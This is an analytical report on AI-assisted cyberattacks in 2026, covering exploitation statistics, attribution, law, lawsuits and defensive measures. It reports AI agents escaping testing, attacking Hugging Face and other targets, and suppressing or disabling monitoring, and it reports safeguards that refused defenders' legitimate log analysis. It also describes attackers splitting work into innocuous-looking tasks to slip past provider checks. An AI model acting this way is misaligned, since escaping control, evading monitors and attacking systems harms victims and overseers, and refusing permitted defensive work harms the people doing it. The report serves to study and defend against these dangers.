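In September Google said it had counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google attributed the rise to the rapid use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison.

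The later count seems to conflict with this. Zero-days also rose by about two-thirds, from 7.5 a month to roughly 12.4, so the two totals seem to have grown together. Google may have learned of some of August's zero-days only after it wrote the September report.

Neither total shows how many flaws attackers found or exploited with AI. Defenders' agents can also add to the totals. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that a security firm's research agent found. Google saw six groups of attackers exploiting it within a week of its disclosure, so the firm's agent contributed to the number of exploited flaws even if none of the six groups used an agent.

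### What 1.4% of a doubled total means

Figures from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, seem more reassuring. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in the public catalog that year. A separate count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

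A steady share of a growing total is still a growing number:

- 1.4% of 48,150 is 674
- 1.4% of 100,222 is 1,403

VulnCheck counted 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026, just under 1.4% of those recorded. If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with the number recorded.

The actual count for 2025 was higher than 674 because the share was higher that year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of those recorded. With almost seven weeks of 2026 left, the count was already 54% higher than in 2025, but the share had fallen, so "steady" is accurate only within 2026.

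Most of the increase came after June. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months, and judged AI's impact "real but modest". If VulnCheck's November count used the same method, it included another 868 flaws from the next four and a half months. At about 190 a month, compared with 83 in the first half, Garrity's conclusion would be out of date.

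But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, showed fewer than 700 after eight months. If that count is right, nearly all of the jump came after August. Attacks may really have surged, or VulnCheck may have added a backlog of older cases or changed how it counts.

The percentage is a poor measure because many of the flaws exploited in a year were recorded in earlier years. Of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in 2025, only 47.7% had numbers from that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). The rest were mostly older flaws that attackers had newly taken up. Zero Day Clock never divides one total by the other, partly because more organizations can now issue flaw numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws and lowers the share without any change in what attackers do. The share for 2026 may also rise later, since evidence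 of exploitation often appears months after a flaw is published.

Cisco Talos found a similar gap using a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

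Talos also pointed out that such lists count each flaw once, however many organizations attackers use it against. The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organizations but could add only two entries. The weak passwords behind the break-ins at 600 firewalls and the stolen tokens behind the Drift thefts added none. Agents could therefore greatly increase the number of victims with little effect on these totals.

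Flaws that researchers find with AI have not so far proved more dangerous than others. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The sample also includes only reported flaws, and attackers have good reason not to report those they find with AI.

### How quickly attackers move

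Companies measure how long attacks take from different starting points, so a figure in minutes and another in days can both be right. The table compares four of these figures, including one from the security company Rapid7, reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Measured by | Result | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
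| CrowdStrike | Average of 29 minutes in 2025 | The intruder controls a first system | The intruder reaches another system |
| CrowdStrike | 88% within 48 hours | Someone publishes a sample attack program | Attacks begin |
| Rapid7 | 71% within a week, third quarter of 2026 | Someone discloses the flaw | Exploitation begins |
| VulnCheck | Median of 80 days, first half of 2026 | The flaw's public record appears | The first evidence of exploitation appears |

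CrowdStrike calls the first of these "breakout time" and described the 2025 average as 65% faster than in 2024. If that means speed rose by 65%, the 2024 average was about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike also said breakout time had fallen by roughly 70% since 2021, which implies an average of about 97 minutes that year. Breakout time therefore fell by about 68 minutes between 2021 and 2025, and about 49 of those minutes had gone by 2024. The first documented agent attacks came in 2025, so agents may have continued the trend but did not start it.

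VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The breakdown in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps explain why.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
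| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median fell partly because attackers began exploiting fewer very old flaws, so the drop is weak evidence that they are exploiting new ones faster. The second row is better evidence of acceleration. In six months, attackers began exploiting almost as many flaws within one to 31 days of publication as they had in all of 2025. We would expect this if more attackers were using AI to work out flaws from their fixes, as exploit_agent did.

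But exploitation on or before the day of publication became less common. The first two rows total 191 flaws in six months, only 14% more than the average of 168 for each half of 2025. Garrity grouped flaws by publication date and found no clear rise in early exploitation.

Rapid7's figure suggests much faster attacks than VulnCheck's, probably because the two companies select different flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first exploit years after publication. An earlier count in Rapid7 (2026) covered only new, high-severity flaws, and if the quarterly figure does too, it leaves out the slowest cases. That earlier count rose from 71 exploited flaws in 2024 to 146 in 2025, so the number was already rising steeply before agents became common among criminals.

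Defenders also became slower to install fixes. The median time rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported by Tenable (2026), another security company. Attackers began 31% of the breaches in that study by exploiting flaws, more than by any other method. The longer delay could have let attackers break into more organizations even if their methods had not changed.

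Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) cites Mandiant's finding that email phishing had fallen to 6% of initial infections, while voice phishing had climbed to 11%. If AI-written messages were driving the rise in break-ins, one might expect email's share to have grown instead. However, Mandiant's clients may not be typical, and AI can help with phone fraud too.

### What each observer misses

Even with more than 625,000 customers, Sophos considers attackers' use of AI hard to prove. In May 2026 it found about a dozen agents developing malware inside a customer's network and testing it against security products. Sophos estimated that the agents had reduced weeks of work to days, and it later linked their operator to ransomware and data theft. Sophos could establish the agents' role only because the attacker had left the development system on a device that it could examine. In many other cases AI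 leaves no trace in a security company's data, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove.

A company can also overstate the role of agents by labeling an attack "AI-enabled" because of one AI-written email. Investigators mostly find careless attackers, and Anthropic's study of 832 accounts covers only its own models.

Whether an attack appears in the totals can depend on who was looking. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, free software for medical records, in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, the first within a day of the flaws receiving their numbers. VulnCheck added the eight flaws involved to its list, but none was on CISA's. All the attacks came from just 12 internet addresses, so the number of attacks is a poor guide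 to the number of attackers. Because the targets were decoys, it also doesn't measure harm to patients.

Published attack programs are an even worse guide. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 programs and write-ups by mid-August 2026, putting it on course for about 40% more than in 2025. But the most common reason its reviewers rejected GitHub postings was that they contained no attack code, and fake AI-written programs had become common for well-known flaws. Most of the programs posted after the two PHP fixes in October did not work either.

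Most of these companies benefit from alarm. CrowdStrike sells fast detection, so it benefits from emphasizing speed. VulnCheck, by contrast, helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from the message that most flaws will never matter. Its calmer conclusions deserve the same scrutiny as CrowdStrike's warnings.

Several of the figures also predate the unattended campaigns of autumn 2026. Sophos wrote in mid-2026 that fully autonomous campaigns remained unconfirmed at scale and called GTG-1002 an anomaly. A few months later, the Cairn agents had broken into more than 100 companies at an estimated cost of $50 per company.

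Loss data from insurers, police and governments would measure harm better than any count of flaws, because it covers money and victims however the attacker got in. But a rise in losses would not show that agents had caused it unless someone also recorded how the attackers worked. An indirect test might be whether losses grow faster among small online shops than among banks, as they should if cheap agents were behind the rise.

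## How investigators and courts establish who was behind an agent

A prosecutor needs a defendant and usually has to prove what that person knew or intended. When an AI agent may have carried out an attack, investigators have to establish whether the intruder was an agent, who operated it, and what the operator intended. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. For example, requests that arrive several times a second suggest that the intruder was software, but they don't show who started it.

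Different people also hold the evidence for each question.

| Question | What the victim may have | What the provider or operator may have |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an agent? | The intruder's pace, hours and reactions to errors | The model's requests and replies |
| Who operated it? | Internet addresses, tools, the language of any messages | Account, payment and login records, personal files |
| What did the operator intend? | A ransom note, the choice of data | Instructions, later questions, what the operator did after seeing the results |

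### Recognizing an agent

The model's provider can recognize an agent directly, because it sees the result of each step come back to the model as input for the next. A victim has to infer from the intruder's behavior that it is an agent, and speed alone is poor evidence. An intruder is more likely to be an agent if it responds to unexpected errors within seconds, tries something suited to each one, and keeps this up all night on several systems. Few scripts can adapt like this, and a person can't do it so quickly in so many places.

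An attacker can disguise an agent by slowing it down or running it only in office hours. A person can also pretend to be an agent, at least in writing, as people did on the social network Moltbook. Even good evidence that an agent was used doesn't rule out human supervision.

A Spanish case shows how little a victim may be able to establish. In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a data breach blamed on an AI agent acting on its own. According to *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026), the agent looked for weaknesses in a company's generic files and then logged in. It searched an application until it found a flaw, which it used to change personal data and reach invoices.

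The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioned that the information came from the affected company's notification and needed further analysis. European law generally gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach after they learn of it, so first notifications are often incomplete. The published accounts don't explain how the company knew that the intruder was an agent. El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* adds that the agent used a well-known language model, but doesn't name it. Pérez Bes pointed out that the use of such a model would not mean anyone had compromised it or its provider, or that its makers had designed it for malicious use.

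None of these accounts identifies an operator. The AEPD was still investigating when *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covered the case on September 16. If the agent used a commercial model, the provider may have account records that lead to someone, but no such records exist if the operator ran an open-weight model on their own computer. The operator's intent is also unclear. A thief could have sent the agent, but the few published facts also fit a customer's agent that went beyond its task while fetching an invoice.

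### Whether agents hide their operators

Agents will probably make attribution harder. Analysts often link break-ins by the intruders' habits, such as the commands they prefer and the spelling mistakes they repeat. An agent's commands depend mostly on its model, which thousands of other customers may also be using.

Operators can also spread the work across tasks, accounts and providers. Anthropic found that GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had divided its attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The group also used several Anthropic accounts. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer switched between providers.

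Work done with models that run on local machines leaves no provider records. Exploit_agent, the system that turned software fixes into attacks, used both leading models and local ones, according to Otto. Shared tools also make attackers harder to identify. Finding an unusual program in two break-ins used to be a good reason to suspect the same group. But at least three separate criminals used Cairn, as did security testers and whoever attacked a US aerospace organization, so finding it is weak evidence of who is responsible.

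Agents keep unusually full records of their instructions, failed attempts and stolen passwords because they need notes to continue a long task. A human intruder doesn't need to write all of this down. GTG-1002's agent documented its attacks so thoroughly that one operator could take over from another. Anyone who obtains such files can read the instructions in the operator's own words, but they still have to check the agent's claims of success.

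Many operators have also left these records on unprotected servers. Current attack agents are noisy too, but noise doesn't identify anyone.

The published cases can't show which effect is stronger, because they don't include operators who hid successfully. They do suggest that when attackers use agents, less of the evidence is on the victim's systems and more is with the operator and the provider.

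### Four attributions and how easily someone could have faked them

Anthropic's account records are strong evidence of what GTG-1002 did, because an attacker can't easily fake thousands of requests that carried out real break-ins. An attacker can much more easily fake the identity attached to an account, by using a false name or a stolen access key. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its public report doesn't set out the evidence for this. The report describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, which would also fit another state or a large criminal gang. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold its other evidence, but outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence was.

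OALABS Research identified the attacker who breached at least 14 companies partly through a résumé he had asked his stolen copy of Claude Code to edit. An attacker could easily plant another person's résumé, but making it consistent with everything else in more than 1,000 sessions would be much harder, so investigators do best to test a clue like this against the rest of the log. The log also contained months of earlier work by the web developer whose server the attacker had taken over. If that work had included the developer's own résumé, a careless investigator could have accused the developer, who was one of the victims.

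The Russian-language comments in exploit_agent's code are the weakest of these clues, because anyone can ask a model to write comments in Russian. Attackers have planted false clues in code before. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put traces in their malware that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

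One comment in exploit_agent is slightly more informative. Otto reports that a settings file contained an instruction to enter access keys there and not in a chat. This sounds like a chatbot's advice to the person it was writing the program for. If so, that person was probably talking to it in Russian, which makes this comment better evidence of the person's language than one that only describes the code. Google described the attackers only as Russian-speaking, which is about all this evidence supports.

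The open Cairn control panels showed the Chinese-speaking operator's instructions, targets and results while the attacks were under way. Faking all this would have been very difficult, because some victims confirmed the break-ins. But the panels were much better evidence of what happened than of who was responsible. Neither Reuters nor NorForge named the operator. The language of the instructions is as easy to fake as exploit_agent's comments, although an operator who expected no one to read the panels had little reason to fake it.

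Of the four cases, only the OALABS case led from an agent to a particular person. The others led to a group, or to speakers of a language that hundreds of millions of people use.

### What hacking laws require a person to know

Laws against unauthorized access usually apply only to people who acted knowingly or deliberately. The main US federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorized. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it.

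None of these laws lets a person escape liability simply by using software. In 1988, long before AI agents, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of machines. A US federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage.

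British law states that the intent to gain unauthorized access need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever companies it can cannot use the vagueness of the order as a defense.

Cases are harder when the person asked for something lawful. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent uses a leaked password to read the competitor's private price list. The owner did not intend or know about the break-in, so hacking laws are hard to apply to the owner. But if the agent reports what it did, and the owner tells it to get next month's prices too, the second break-in is deliberate on the owner's part. An agent's reports can therefore give its user the knowledge that a prosecutor has to prove.

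An owner who avoids reading the reports may still be treated as knowing what is in them. The US Supreme Court has held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, so a prosecutor would have to show that the owner suspected a break-in, which is difficult without records of what the owner saw.

The maker of a tool is further from the crime. Cairn's developer wrote that if people used it for harmful attacks, "that is not my intention", according to Claims Journal. Intention is only part of the legal question, because in Britain it can be an offense to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want them to. California's law also covers people who knowingly help provide a means of illegal access. Legitimate testers use Cairn, which supports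 the developer's account, because a tool with many lawful users is not necessarily "likely" to be used for crime in any given case. Helping a user whose criminal purpose was obvious would be much harder to defend.

A model provider usually knows even less about a particular attack. A cover story like GTG-1002's can hide the purpose of the work, and a stolen access key can hide who is doing it. If a provider recognized an attack and kept serving the account, it could no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know. It could also be sued for negligence, which depends on whether it took reasonable care, not on whether it meant harm.

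### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI developed the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It also set up the test and ran the agents, so it can't blame a customer. Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court treat OpenAI's responsibility differently.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, was the first to sue OpenAI, on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, including by taking or using data without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

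LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This weakens the excuse that an agent went beyond its instructions. The law removes only that defense, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. It applies to suits by people who claim harm, so it would not help a prosecutor in a criminal trial.

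LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support, since the company resumed its hacking tests two days after finding a compromised internal system. But that system belonged to OpenAI, which later approached Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim. LASST will have a difficult case if the court decides that OpenAI had to know about the entry into Hugging Face itself, and a stronger one if it was enough to know that the agents were likely to enter other people's systems.

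California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the unfair competition law as a ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Neither law generally requires proof that a company meant to hurt anyone.

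Bonta therefore has less need to show what OpenAI intended. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and deliberately left out safeguards that its public products have. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs suggests that the company knew about them, while missing them suggests poor monitoring. A hacking charge would depend heavily on which it did, but Bonta's claim that the company's safeguards were inadequate could succeed either way.

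Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets besides Hugging Face, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those losses of control may not have involved an attack, so the figure is not a count of victims. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarizes further allegations, including that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used a shared message board went on to attack Hugging Face.

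California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face. The court could instead count misleading statements.

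*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. His reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it is less helpful on foreseeability, because a company could be expected to prepare for a problem that every major lab knows about.

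The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI chose to let outside investigators study the Hugging Face incident. A court may have to decide how much it must hand over about the other incidents.

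### Agent identifiers and activity records

Some proposals would make agents easier to trace from the start. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses activity logs, which would record what an agent does, and identifiers, which would show that an agent is involved and which one it is. An identifier could also point to the person or company responsible. An identifier that is just a label would be easy to copy, but an agent could sign its requests cryptographically, and a website could check the signature against a published key.

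Labels would probably have helped more in some of the 2026 incidents than in others. If the British AI Security Institute had labeled its test agents' internet traffic, the people the agents targeted could have quickly found out whom to call. A label pointing to a registered owner would also have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, trace the agent that attacked him. A label would probably have done less at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were not supposed to reach the internet and used other people's accounts when they did.

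One objection is that criminals will not label their agents. Supporters can answer that identifiers would still help to explain accidents, and that websites could treat unlabeled agents with more suspicion once most honest operators used labels. Providers could also label the agents that run on their services, whether or not the customer wanted it, but a criminal could then switch to an open-weight model and leave the label off.

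Theft is a more serious problem. An attacker who uses a stolen AI account might also get its owner's identifier, and an attacker who takes control of a company's own agent would be acting under a genuine identifier. A signature would then prove which agent or account sent a request, but not who was giving the orders. Investigators who relied too heavily on the signature could blame the victim.

Activity records can help establish who was behind an agent, because they may show when its instructions changed and where they came from. They are only reliable if the agent can't alter them. Boone reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Records therefore need to be stored where the agent has no write permission.

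Detailed records also create a privacy problem, since an agent that handles customers' emails may copy those emails into its log. The AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (February 2026) advises organizations that use agents to process personal data. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the guidance calls for limits on agents' memory and logs, set retention periods, and pseudonymized records, in which codes replace people's names.

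Investigators would often prefer that organizations keep more records for longer, because an organization may not discover a break-in for months and can't know in advance which records will matter. Pseudonymized records, which replace names with codes, are a partial compromise because someone with the separate key can still connect a code to a person. Organizations could also keep a brief record of each action and who ordered it, and delete the text the agent read sooner. Criminals can delete their own logs, but so far many have left them where researchers could find them.

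## How providers, defenders and governments had responded by December 2026

Providers, organizations and governments have tried to prevent attacks or limit the damage. Account bans and limits on the strongest models mainly reduce scale, narrower permissions for an organization's own agents reduce leverage, and good records reduce ambiguity. Some of these measures have made defenders' work harder.

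### Banned accounts and blocked requests

Anthropic found the 832 banned accounts in its study through automated detection and its own investigators. Guru and colleagues write that the company has since started looking for signs that an agent is carrying out several steps of an attack by itself. Safeguards on its most capable models also block some requests immediately, such as those for developing ransomware or copying data out in bulk.

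Someone whose account is banned can continue with another account, a stolen access key or a different model. GTG-1002 had several accounts, and the operator of the matplotlib agent switched between providers. The operator of the Cairn campaign apparently used DeepSeek's models and possibly Anthropic's too, so a ban by Anthropic might have slowed the campaign but would not have ended it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University notes in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) that attackers can turn to open models, which may be harder to set up but cost less.

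In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. One long simulated attack cost roughly $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker who loses access to the best closed models can therefore switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind, and may save money.

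The provider also can't monitor attackers after they leave its service. But if it warns the victims as well as banning the attackers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, the victims can remove the intruders whichever model the group uses next.

### Holding back the strongest model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without help. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

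In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Limiting a model's release reduces the scale of attacks only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, which took about five months in the case of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that its safeguards were easy to get around. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation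 (CAISI) also examined GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

As a small precaution, Z.ai held back its model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but few organizations could fix and update their software in that time.

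### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

The value of Anthropic's five-month head start depends on how many flaws people fixed, and the public record of fixes is discouraging. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review by VulnCheck that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The table compares these figures with those in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

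| Status | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, including unchecked ones | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months, the number of reports waiting for a fix grew by 2,770 and the number of fixes by 15.

However, the ledger undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed the ledger's total. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers may have fixed some of the duplicates after someone else reported them.

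People are the bottleneck in reviewing and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. Flaws that pass review go to maintainers, who in the spring took two weeks on average to fix a serious one. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

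The new service lets projects sign up for free scans but leaves them more of the checking. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that curl, which had ended its bug bounty in January, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. The reports came from one of the strongest models available, but the maintainers still had to spend time ruling out those 19.

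Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic's business customers used a Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. The difference suggests that open-source projects need more people who can check and release fixes at least as much as they need more scanning. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company is gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

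Fixes also take time to install, and meanwhile attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, as exploit_agent did. A large batch of fixes therefore makes software safer in the long run but reveals more flaws that attackers can exploit before the fixes are installed.

### The refusal at Hugging Face

Safeguards on public models can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff first sent records of the intruder's actions to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face's own account does not name them.

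The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left the company's systems. It advised other organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

OALABS's logs show the opposite error. The agents seldom refused the man who broke into at least 14 companies, because most of his requests looked like ordinary security testing. The victim's records at Hugging Face, by contrast, looked like an attack. A safeguard that relies on the content of a request will make both mistakes, and making it stricter reduces one but increases the other.

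*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a case like Hugging Face's, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a software team's security requests.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). But Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

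Providers have responded by checking who their users are. Anthropic lets verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar program after the break-in. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic combined its verification program with Glasswing in October 2026, creating three levels of access. Verification would probably have prevented the refusal if Hugging Face had signed up in advance. It helps a small company less if the company doesn't think about incident response until the day of an attack, and a criminal who steals a verified account would get its privileges.

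### The dispute over open-weight models

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights, the files needed to run it, but attackers could use it too. Developers cannot recall published weights, and users can often train a model to stop refusing requests.

Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find flaws in an open model. It adds that relying on a few closed models is itself risky, since they can also fail or be breached. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a related argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have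 strong tools too, not just the organizations a closed lab selects.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published in July. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

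Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs would benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and critics such as Sacks warn of rules that protect the largest companies. Many of the letter's signatories sell services built on open models. But OpenAI also signed the letter, so the disagreement does not follow company lines neatly.

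The evidence from 2026 partly supports each case. Hugging Face benefited from an open model during a real incident, and using it kept sensitive data in house. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider records. Two weeks later, NorForge described the Cairn campaign, which apparently ran at least partly on models from DeepSeek, a company that also publishes open weights.

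The time it takes to repair flaws gives some support to Amodei's doubt. An attacker and a defender with the same model can find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker can exploit it immediately, but the defender has to write a fix, release it and persuade thousands of organizations to install it. Equal access more clearly helps defenders with work that ends with the analysis, such as reading an intruder's logs.

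### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before releasing it. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wrote that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

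Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

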